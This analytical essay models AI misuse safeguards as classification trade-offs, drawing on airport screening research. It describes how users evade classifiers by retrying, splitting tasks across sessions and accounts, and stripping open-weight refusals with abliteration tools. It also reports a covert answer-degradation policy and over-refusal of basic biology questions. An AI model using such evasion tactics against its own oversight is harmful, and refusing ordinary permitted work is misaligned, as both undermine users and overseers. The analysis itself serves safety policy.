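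Verification also reduces privacy, because it ties a real name to a record of questions. Anthropic leaves the ID images and selfies with a contractor, Persona, which may use them only for verification and fraud prevention and must delete them within set limits. Anthropic can look up the records when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Retaining conversations is a separate burden. Anthropic began to keep data from Fable 5 users for 30 days, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the change carried real costs with customers. A firm with trade secrets may prefer a weaker model whose provider stores nothing.

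Attackers can borrow or steal an identity that passes verification. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), hackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took AI access keys from one target's software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This may be why the Cyber Verification Program makes participants replace such keys at least every seven days and will stop allowing them for Defense Access on December 15. Another actor posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting a proposal for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon.

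Genuine credentials can mislead too. One of the ShinyHunters hackers claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for responsibly reporting flaws to two companies the hacker was also extorting. A background check would have found a record of public-spirited work. Anthropic gives a much larger example, the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them its overall purpose. They would have passed any check of their qualifications and answered truthfully about their intentions.

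Identity checks therefore probably work best against amateurs, who have no laboratory or employer to cite. H could be very low against a state programme staffed by real scientists. Whether that matters depends on how much the programme would gain from the model, since its scientists already know much of what an amateur does not.

### When nobody can read the attribute: nationality

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered restrictions on the models based on nationality, which Anthropic had no means of checking. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company responded by suspending both models for everyone.

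Rough substitutes for nationality were available, such as a customer's location, but they fail in the cases the order singled out, like that of a French engineer working in California. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It also points out that many people reach a model through their employer's internal tools or through software that sends requests automatically. Anthropic might therefore know an account holder's nationality but nothing about the person using the model.

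An imperfect check wouldn't have been enough anyway. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 50 million of them were foreign nationals and a check caught 99%, 500,000 people would still have had access that the order forbade. Each would have been a violation, whether or not the person would have misused the model. Once the government had defined the harmful case as any foreign user, π was very large and r was close to zero, so only a near-perfect classifier could have been better than a blanket suspension.

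Nationality was also a poor signal of who might use the technique that worried the government, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Almost all foreign users were harmless, and an American could have used the technique just as well. The order therefore had a high F to begin with, and Anthropic's suspension raised it to 100%. Customers could use Anthropic's other models, which limited their individual losses, but the company's loss may have been large. DW called the order a potentially major setback for Anthropic's plan to go public.

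Anthropic never built a nationality check for these models. It instead trained its new classifier for the reported technique, and the government lifted the order after Anthropic shared its work with government testers. In effect, the two sides went from classifying people to classifying requests. Identity did help a small group regain access sooner. On June 26, five days before Fable 5 returned to the public, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Anthropic already knew who these customers were, and there were few enough to approve by name.

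### When nobody can read the attribute: age

Age is also hard to determine, but a developer can estimate it and offer something between full access and none. OpenAI predicts whether a ChatGPT user is a minor and, when in doubt, provides a version meant for teenagers. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, bans minors from open-ended chat. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude entirely. According to Times of AI, Anthropic locks out users it flags as under 18 until they prove their age, and some adults say it flagged them by mistake. These complaints show that F isn't zero, but not how large it is.

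A ban on minors is a targeted restriction rather than a blanket one, because the developer has to decide who is a minor. The developer can therefore use the same age classifier to ban minors or to switch them to a teen version. A classification error has different consequences in each case, so the developer needs a different level of confidence before acting.

Take some invented values. An adult gets a value of 1 from the full service, and shutting out a minor averts a harm of 4, after subtracting whatever good the service would have done them. A ban is then worthwhile if the probability that the user is a minor is above 1/(1+4), or 20%. Now suppose that the teen version costs an adult only 0.2 but averts 60% of the harm, or 2.4. It is worthwhile above 0.2/(0.2+2.4), or about 7.7%. Comparing the two with each other, the ban does better only when the probability is above one in three:

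| Probability that the user is a minor | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 7.7% | Full service |
| 7.7% to 33% | Teen version |
| Above 33% | Ban |

On these numbers, it makes sense to give the teen version to users whose age is in doubt, since a mild restriction is worth imposing on weaker evidence. On the same numbers, a developer with no age signal should give the teen version to everyone if a tenth of users are minors, and to nobody if only a twentieth are.

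The ranking changes if the teen version averts little harm. If it averted only 15% of the harm, or 0.6, it would be worthwhile only above a probability of 25%, where a ban is already the better choice, so it would have no role. Character.AI may be in this position. If the danger for a teenager lies in long conversations with an invented companion, making those conversations milder might not remove much of it.

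Letting adults appeal reduces the harm of a false positive, and in 2026 Anthropic extended appeals beyond age. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* describes a privacy policy, due to take effect on July 8, under which the company may let users it has flagged, mainly for possible fraud, verify their identity instead of banning them immediately. Only flagged users face the check, which is much less intrusive than asking everyone for a passport. Identity checks work less well for age than for nationality because a teenager may have a parent's ID within reach, though the accompanying selfie makes that ID harder to use.

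### Behaviour over time, and the closed biology accounts

The remaining signal is what someone does over weeks or months, which can expose a purpose that no single request reveals. In one of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request looked mundane, and the scheme became clear only from the whole record, which included briefings that explicitly described evading European trade controls.

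Several of the groups in the same collection seem to have understood this. A weapons team in Yemen split its work across sessions so that no single session showed its full intent. Anthropic blocked many of its requests and eventually banned its accounts, but by then the team had test-fired a guided rocket (apparently without success) and built simulation tools that didn't need Claude. A Russian group designing a drone swarm used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so someone reviewing accounts one by one would have cleared most of the group.

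Anthropic has also given actors it observed misusing Claude a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on their threat profile and on how much the model contributed to the harm. These scores could help investigators set priorities, but they aren't evidence that behaviour can distinguish new misusers from ordinary customers, because Anthropic scored only actors it had already identified as misusers.

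The five biology cases are the hardest in the September collection. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, used a service that stored no data, and was built to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. The other cases involved bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, animal venoms, and bacterial and viral toxins.

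Anthropic closed the accounts, although the chikungunya operator returned within days. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could endanger them. The research could have led to vaccines or painkillers as well as weapons. All the cases involved concealment, mainly of the user's location.

Anthropic bars whole countries from using Claude, so anyone there who wants to use it has to hide their location. A chemist working on paint and a chemist working on nerve agents would both need a proxy. Among these users, harmless people hide their location almost as often as harmful ones, so hiding it is excellent evidence that someone broke the regional rule but very weak evidence of harm. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of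 them ordinary civilian science.

Other kinds of concealment are more suspicious. In the fifth case, a researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and a viral protein vague in quarterly progress reports to a national research programme. People without a proxy problem have much less reason to do that, though there are innocent explanations, such as protecting unpublished results.

The closures may still have been right. A developer doesn't have to establish intent, only that the risk exceeds B/(B+L), the threshold probability above which it outweighs the loss to an innocent scientist. If the work could produce a pandemic virus, L is so large that a probability well below 1% might be enough. However, B should include more than the lost access. The CBS News headline *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* would be very damaging to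 a named researcher who was actually working on a vaccine.

The loss is also smaller when the developer limits people to a weaker model instead of shutting them out. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all of them with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on the stronger models blocked high-risk work of this kind. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In the two cases on venoms and toxins, by contrast, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

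Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such technical fields, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. Its cases support the claim about classifiers better than the claim about trusted access. The five sets of users were working scientists, at least some of them at credible institutions, and a check on qualifications might well have admitted them. A programme could have kept them out only by judging the institute or the country and turning away everyone who worked there.

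## Users who adapt to the classifier

The range of conditions in which a classifier beats a blanket restriction depends on its hit rate, H, which can fall once harmful users adapt to the classifier. They may try again after a refusal, spread a long task over many requests, or learn which users the classifier lets through. A hit rate measured on a test set, where each case appears once, does not reflect these adaptations.

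### Trying again

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and a refusal has no further consequences. Someone who asks once has a 5% chance of getting an answer. If they try 20 times, and the classifier catches each attempt independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The classifier still catches 95% of requests, but it stops only about 36% of people who try 20 times, and the second figure matters more if a single answer is enough to do the harm.

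Repeated attempts by harmful users can change the best policy. With one harmful user in 1,000, the strong classifier from the earlier comparison (H = 95%, F = 0.5%) was best for L between about 5 and 19,900. If each harmful user tries 20 times while benign users ask once, it is best only for L between about 14 and 1,550, and a blanket restriction is best above that range.

To hold an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once to 5%, the classifier would have to catch 99.74% of attempts if the attacker makes 20, and 99.995% if the attacker makes 1,000. Anthropic set itself a more modest goal when it launched Fable 5. It thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and wanted any that remained to be slow and costly enough for it to step in before anyone used them at scale. Raising H, the share of attempts the classifier catches, helps with this goal because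 an attacker needs 1/(1−H) attempts on average to succeed, which is 20 at an H of 95% and 1,000 at 99.9%.

### Tasks with many steps

Repetition can also help the firm. If a harmful task takes 20 requests, the classifier flags each of them only 20% of the time, and the first flag closes the account, about 1% of harmful users (0.8²⁰) will finish. But if the classifier also flags 1% of benign users' requests, 18% of benign users will lose their accounts within 20 requests.

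The firm could instead wait for a second or third flag. The table treats the whole 20-step task as one case, and its first row shows the classifier's window on a single request.

| Rule | Harmful users stopped (H) | Benign users locked out (F) | Window for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 20% | 1% | 0.81 to 20 |
| Close at the first flag | 98.8% | 18.2% | 0.014 to 5.4 |
| Close at the second flag | 93.1% | 1.7% | 0.07 to 55 |
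| Close at the third flag | 79.4% | 0.1% | 0.21 to 790 |

A classifier that is nearly useless on single requests can still be very good at stopping long tasks. Closing accounts at the first flag gives the smallest loss when r is between 0.014 and about 0.35. When r is between about 0.35 and about 8.6, waiting for the second flag gives the smallest loss.

These figures overstate how well the rule works. Before the first flag, a harmful user gets answers to about four steps on average, some of which may be useful elsewhere. Benign users also make far more than 20 requests over the life of an account. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, but if the flags fell at random, 39% of people who sent 1,000 queries would get at least one. A firm that closes accounts should therefore count flags over a limited period.

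### When attempts aren't independent

This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. If a classifier gives the same question the same score every time, repeating the question doesn't help the user, which favours the firm. In the extreme case, 5% of harmful users get through on the first attempt, the rest never do, and H stays at 95% per person.

Users also learn from refusals, which helps attackers. In Anthropic's 2025 public test, four people got through all eight questions, all of them in the last two of the seven days. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. That looks like learning, although working through eight questions takes time even without it.

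A technique that works for one person can also spread to others and lower H. Suppose a tenth of harmful users adopt a technique that always works against a classifier with an H of 95%. H falls to 85.5%, and the lower end of its window rises from 0.05 to about 0.15. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Two of its four criteria relate to how fast a technique could spread: how much human effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it.

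In long tasks, the firm is worse off if the classifier's results are correlated across a harmful user's steps. Suppose a tenth of harmful users write in a way the classifier never flags, and it flags the others often enough to keep the average at 20% per step. Then about 11% of harmful users finish the 20 steps, instead of 1%. Correlation across a benign user's steps has the opposite effect on F. If all the false flags fall on one user in 20, about 5% of benign users lose their accounts instead of 18%. But nearly everyone in that group loses their account, and they are probably the people whose legitimate work looks most like misuse.

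### Airport screening

Aviation security researchers have studied this kind of adaptation in the most detail. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which scored passengers against a secret profile and picked those with the highest scores for a closer search. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that this made airports less secure than choosing passengers at random would. Passengers could tell whether the system had picked them, so a group could learn which of its members the system ignored.

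Their model gives an airport enough staff to search 8% of passengers closely. A close search finds an armed attacker's weapon 75% of the time, and the ordinary check finds it 25% of the time. They chose these figures arbitrarily. If the airport picks the 8% at random, it catches 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29% of attackers. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, and the attackers' group sends only people whom the profile doesn't pick, it catches 26%.

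The profile picks 6% of all passengers, so it is better than random selection only if it picks more than 6% of attackers, meaning H must exceed F. Most weak classifiers meet that condition on a test set, but here the attackers choose whom to send, and they can push H down to zero while F stays at 6%.

A better profile offered little protection against attackers who tested it. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several profiles. Under their assumptions, the sharpest profile would have an AUC of about 0.96 and would flag roughly 83% of attackers who hadn't tested it. But with this profile, CAPS did worse than random selection once an attacker had gone unflagged on four trial runs, and the profile was useless after six.

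The best result in their model came from raising the ordinary check's detection rate from 25% to 40% for everybody and choosing people at random for the closer search, which caught 42.8% of attackers. They also pointed to the Israeli airline El Al, which questioned every passenger on every flight and hadn't had a terrorist incident in over 30 years. But El Al is a small airline, and questioning all 639 million passengers that American airports handled each year would have required a very large B.

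### Does testing the system help the attacker?

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that testing can also discourage an attack. They imagine a lone attacker who will go ahead only with at least a 25% chance of success. The system has a 60% chance of selecting the attacker for a closer search, which stops 85% of attacks, while the ordinary check stops 20%. Without a test, the attacker has a 41% chance of success and so goes ahead. With a test, the attacker gives up if selected and otherwise succeeds 80% of the time, so the overall chance of success falls to 32%.

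This depends on the attacker being alone, or nearly so. If a group has two members and the system rates them independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes unselected, and the group's chance of success is 51%, higher than without testing. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for groups, but they doubt that the ratings are independent, because intelligence services may notice that the members know each other. They also doubt that terrorist groups have an endless supply of recruits. These are fair objections to Chakrabarti and Strauss, although a group needs to find only one person who goes unselected.

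Martonosi and Barnett also favor improving the check on everybody. If the closer search includes the ordinary one, a gain of five percentage points in the ordinary check raises the chance of stopping an attack by five points. The same gain in the profile's hit rate adds only 1.5 points in their main example, because it affects only the extra attackers it flags, and helps only as much as the closer search outperforms the ordinary one. Deterrence can multiply these gains. If the minimum chance of success that attackers will accept is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, the five-point improvement in the ordinary check lowers the overall risk of a successful attack from 52% to 42%. They stress that nobody knows the real parameters.

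### Checking in proportion to risk

Press (2009) showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that profiling can be inefficient even if nobody adapts. Suppose one person in a population of N is dangerous, and person i is that person with probability pᵢ. A checkpoint picks people one at a time, choosing person i with probability qᵢ each time, whether or not that person has already been checked. It takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach person i, so the expected number of checks needed to find the dangerous person is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over everybody.

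The sum is N whether the checkpoint picks people uniformly (qᵢ = 1/N) or in proportion to risk (qᵢ = pᵢ). The extra attention to risky people gains nothing in the second case because the checkpoint keeps searching the same innocent people with high scores. The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so someone nine times as likely to be dangerous is checked three times as often.

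Suppose one person in a group of 1,000 is dangerous, and 100 of the 1,000 are each nine times as likely as the others to be that person. Uniform checking and checking in proportion to risk both need 1,000 checks on average to find the dangerous person, and checking in proportion to the square root of risk needs 800. An authority that could check each person once, starting with the riskiest, would need only about 300. Press's result is therefore mainly an argument against checking people without tracking who has already been checked.

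### What carries over to AI systems

The largest difference is that an automated classifier can score every request, whereas airport staff could search only 8% of passengers. Random checks beat profiling at the airport partly because of that limit, which doesn't apply at the first stage of an AI developer's filter. A developer can also record whom it has investigated and cleared, which removes most of the waste that Press identified.

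Checking capacity is limited again at the later stages, which take more compute or human time. Anthropic's first-stage probe passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier, and human investigators can read far less than that. A user who knows what the probe doesn't flag can avoid the later stages, just as a passenger who isn't selected for extra screening goes through only the metal detector. Press's square-root rule also becomes more relevant for investigators, because they can't clear an account permanently. When a single check may miss the culprit, even the optimal strategy has to repeat checks, and Press found that square-root checking then comes closer to the optimum.

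An airline passenger needs a ticket and a day to test airport screening, while a chatbot user can test a classifier in a few seconds and normally learns the result at once. Chakrabarti and Strauss noted that nobody can find out whether a baggage scanner detects explosives without bringing some, and that a failed test ends in arrest. Similarly, testing a classifier that responds to harmful content is risky if the developer keeps records and acts on them, but a user can test a system that relies only on who the user is by asking an innocent question.

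### Random checks, bans and pooled evidence

A developer can closely review a random sample of the requests its classifier clears. Suppose it reviews 2% of them and recognises harm three-quarters of the time. A user who evades the classifier then has a 1.5% chance of being caught on each harmful request, which rises to 26% over 20 requests and 95% over 200. Random checks are therefore useful against long campaigns but almost useless against a single dangerous answer. Users can't avoid the checks by learning the classifier's rules. A large developer would need another model to do the reviewing, and every user would have to accept that it might read their conversations.

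Random review also helps a developer estimate H, because it samples the traffic that the classifier cleared. The sample has to be very large, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful and H is 95%, 100,000 cleared requests would contain only about five misses.

Bans make each failed attempt cost money. If every flag closes an account and a new one costs $10, an attacker facing an H of 95% loses 19 accounts and $190 on average before succeeding. That would deter many casual users, though some will switch to another model, and it would hardly affect a state programme or a profitable criminal group. Identity checks raise the cost much further. Wrong bans also harm legitimate users, which is another reason to offer appeals and to wait for more than one flag.

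The lockout rules in the table work only if the firm can connect one person's requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that pooling evidence across accounts caught spread-out misuse about 30% earlier than judging each conversation alone, although the advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew. Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly because some attacks run across many requests.

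### Hiding the criteria

The government closely guarded the profile CAPS used to screen airport passengers, but secrecy wasn't enough of a defence because passengers could still see whether the system had picked them. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore advised that, if the system stayed in use, passengers shouldn't be able to tell they had been flagged.

Research on strategic classification suggests that keeping a classifier secret can backfire. The field studies classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result, as loan applicants might with a bank. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule as responding to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the upper limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1−γ), where γ is close to 1 if people have long memories.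 At a γ of 0.9, that is a factor of ten. This limit covers the worst case, so secrecy could typically cause far fewer extra mistakes.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains why openness can help. A decision-maker gains by hiding its random choices from a pure opponent, but gains by revealing them when people's interests partly match its own. AI systems face both kinds of user. If people know why a question about overdoses triggers a filter, a nurse can explain the context, but a poisoner can invent one. Secrecy is easier to justify in the rare areas where most of those who would adapt are harmful.

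### The dispute over Fable 5's invisible safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic tried hiding from users that their requests had been flagged. Fable 5's 319-page system card described a restriction on help with developing frontier language models, including help with designing chips for machine learning (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic would weaken the answers to flagged requests by changing the prompt or adjusting the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

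Anthropic's reasoning matched the advice about airports. According to a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic thought that visible safeguards had to be robust because users could probe them, and that they would take time to get right. It thought invisible safeguards could be much narrower, with very few false positives. Hiding the flag was a way to keep F low without lowering H.

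Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies. According to Understanding AI, critics also worried that benchmark testers couldn't tell whether a poor answer reflected the model's ability or the safeguard.

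Anthropic reversed its decision the day after the release and apologised for making the wrong trade-off. Its *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, describes a classifier that switches flagged requests to the latest Opus model and notifies the user. For requests made through the developer interface, it instead gives a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would temporarily increase false positives.

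In the decision model, F counts only the people a classifier flags, but hidden flags also harm people who aren't flagged, because they can't be sure they weren't. The blogger thezvi argued that a hidden policy affecting 0.03% of requests is worse than a visible downgrade affecting 0.3% if users behind 3% of requests start to suspect their answers. On those numbers, the hidden policy does more total harm to benign users if doubting an answer is more than about 9% as bad for them as a downgrade. That seems likely for a researcher who has to repeat an experiment to rule out interference.

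Secrecy also deprives the developer of information, because users can't report mistaken flags they never see. After the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report such flags so it could tune its classifiers. Outsiders also couldn't check the 0.03% figure, and many of Anthropic's critics assumed the true rate was higher.

The outcry is imperfect evidence of how much harm secrecy does. It came mostly from a small and vocal group of AI researchers, and nobody has published figures on lost customers. Some of the anger was about the restriction itself, which Anthropic kept. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. However, in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, Lambert accepted the visible biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's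 rights, and called the restriction in the system card the damaging part.

If a developer tells users when it has flagged them, it should expect harmful users to learn roughly where the classifier's boundary lies, so it may need a wider safety margin.

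## Partial restrictions and substitutes

The comparison so far treats a restriction as all or nothing. A restricted benign user loses the whole value of an answer, B, and a restricted harmful user can't do the harm at all. Few real restrictions work like that. A flagged user may get an answer from a weaker model, and someone whom one company refuses can ask another company's model. Three shares describe how far a restriction falls short:

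- β is the share of their value that benign users lose, which is 1 if a refusal leaves them with nothing;
- γ is the share of the harm that the restriction prevents on the developer's own system;
- α is the share of that prevented harm that happens anyway, because harmful users turn to other tools.

A restricted benign case then costs βB, and a restricted harmful case averts γ(1−α)L. Putting these in place of B and L multiplies the cost ratio r by

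β / (γ(1−α)).

The range in which a classifier is the best policy depends only on H and F, so changing r does not shift it.

### One filter and three different answers

The chemistry filter is the best policy when r is between 0.67 and 1.5. Suppose a firm's r is 1, so the filter is the best choice if the firm refuses the questions it restricts. If the firm instead answers those questions with a weaker model, benign users lose 20% of the value of an answer (β = 0.2) and 90% of the harm is prevented (γ = 0.9). This lowers r to 0.22, which is below that range, so the firm should send everybody's chemistry questions to the weaker model.

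This assumes that harmful users cannot switch to other tools. If 80% of the harm that a restriction blocks happens anyway through those tools, r rises to 1.11 and the filter is best again. If 90% does, r rises to 2.22 and the firm should restrict nobody. The table gives the total loss as a share of the harm that would occur without any restriction.

| α | Adjusted r | Restrict nobody | Fallback for everybody | Fallback for the flagged |
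|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.03 |

The filter is the best option only when α is between about 0.67 and 0.85, and at 0.8 it reduces the loss by less than 3%, which might not justify the cost of running it. The blanket fallback removes 70% of the loss when there are no substitutes. A firm with a weak filter should therefore put more effort into estimating α than into making small improvements to the filter.

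The firm could also combine the two measures, refusing the questions its filter flags and sending the rest to the weaker model. With no substitutes, this gives a loss of 0.56, worse than the fallback alone, because the refusals prevent little extra harm and affect 40% of benign users. Refusals work better than fallbacks when the classifier can tell users apart. With the strong classifier from earlier (H = 0.95, F = 0.005), refusing only the flagged questions gives a loss of about 0.06, against 0.15 if they go to the weaker model.

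When harm is severe enough, though, even a firm with a weak filter should refuse rather than fall back to a weaker model. The weaker model still allows a tenth of the harm, and if r for a full refusal were 0.02, that tenth would outweigh all the benign value of the traffic. A developer that falls back to a weaker model on very dangerous subjects must believe that the model gives harmful users almost no help.

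### Biology on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a spokesperson said a much more conservative approach was now necessary because models had become far better at real scientific tasks and malicious people could use them for high-risk research.

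Anthropic gave further reasons in August. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's tests suggested that the model could give a weapons developer capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic also cited the US intelligence agencies' judgement, in their 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

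If Anthropic is right that a weapons developer couldn't get this help elsewhere, α was low at launch. There is also some evidence that γ was high. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

Most benign users probably lost little, judging by tests that The Verge ran and 凤凰网 reported. Fable 5 declined questions about cell membranes, mitochondria, the causes of hay fever, asthma drugs, antibiotic resistance and how mRNA vaccines work, but Opus 4.8 then gave a full answer in nearly every case. Fable 5 answered chemistry and cybersecurity questions more readily. It briefly described the explosive TNT, for example, but not how to make it.

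A fallback thus sorts requests by difficulty without anyone guessing users' motives. The weaker model can explain mitochondria as well as a student needs, but it can't do much for somebody engineering a virus. This works as long as benign questions are easy and harmful ones are hard. Suppose a student loses 5% of the value of an answer to the interruption (β = 0.05), with γ at 0.95 and α at 0.1. This multiplies r by about 0.06, so even if the firm's only alternative were the weak chemistry filter, the blanket measure would be best until the benign value of biology answers was more than 11 times the harm. For a professional researcher who needs the stronger model, β might be 0.6, which multiplies r by 0.7. The fallback is then hardly better for benign users than a refusal.

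Users' complaints suggest that the interruption itself wasn't trivial. When Fable 5 returned on July 1 after the export-control suspension, people posted screenshots of it declining to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) quotes the notice they received, which warned that the safeguards "may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work". Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some sessions stopped mid-task, which is far more disruptive than a slightly weaker answer to a single question.

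Anthropic says it checked that the narrower classifier it released in August still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gave no figure. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but the loss on benign requests probably fell by much less, because a weaker model could handle the requests that no longer fall back. Suppose that 85 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were easy questions with a loss of 0.05 each and the other 15 were professional ones with a loss of 0.6 each. Removing the 85 easy ones would then have cut the total loss by only about a third.

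The remaining loss falls mostly on professional researchers in fields such as virology, whose requests still go to Opus 5. A fallback can't use difficulty to separate their benign requests from dangerous ones, since both are hard.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Anthropic could change its biology classifier in August because the classifier runs on servers it controls, between the user and the model. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control because users run the model on their own machines. It can supply a classifier with the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but the classifier is a separate program that a user who intends harm won't run.

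Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, but people now remove these refusals by altering the model's weights, a technique called abliteration. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a tool called Heretic automates this. A user types two lines of instructions, and the process can take a few minutes. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

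According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The altered model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. Heretic's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

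Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a similar conclusion in 2026 when they tested several open-weight models for biological risks. Steph Guerra, who leads the work, said that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. The models' abilities were comparable to those of frontier models. Guerra cautioned that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent, and each step can fail.

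Refusals that users can remove may be worse than no refusals. Suppose an open-weight model has the same H and F as the chemistry filter, 60% and 40%. If nine in ten harmful users and one in ten benign users remove the refusals, H falls to 6% and F to 36%. The safeguard then stops benign users six times as often as harmful ones, so either default is better than keeping it.

This leaves the developer of an open-weight model with blanket options. It can withhold the weights, weaken the model for everyone before release, or accept the harm. To choose well, it needs to know how much the model could help a harmful user once the safeguards are gone, and few developers seem to find out. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights and checked 37 model families released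 between 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release. During development, it found hacking material in the text used for a middle stage of training and in its reinforcement-learning tasks, which a model practises and is rewarded for completing. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from both and left general programming in place. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's stated aim of not releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

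The estimate of how much harm the cuts prevented depends on how one interprets the hacking scores Constantin reported, which were 81% with the cuts and 90.5% without them. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%, so the cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point rise, or about a sixth. If harm rises in proportion to the score, γ is about 0.17. But the cuts also doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. If the tasks it can no longer do are the hardest and most dangerous ones, γ could be much higher.

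β was probably small. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company advertises progress in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, and few people who use the model for those need it to break into software. Security teams do lose something, since Moonshot itself says that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software. If the average benign user loses 2% of the model's value, a γ of 0.17 multiplies r by 0.12. No classifier is available, so the only comparison is with releasing the model uncut. For a developer with an r of 1, the cuts are then worthwhile unless α is above 0.88.

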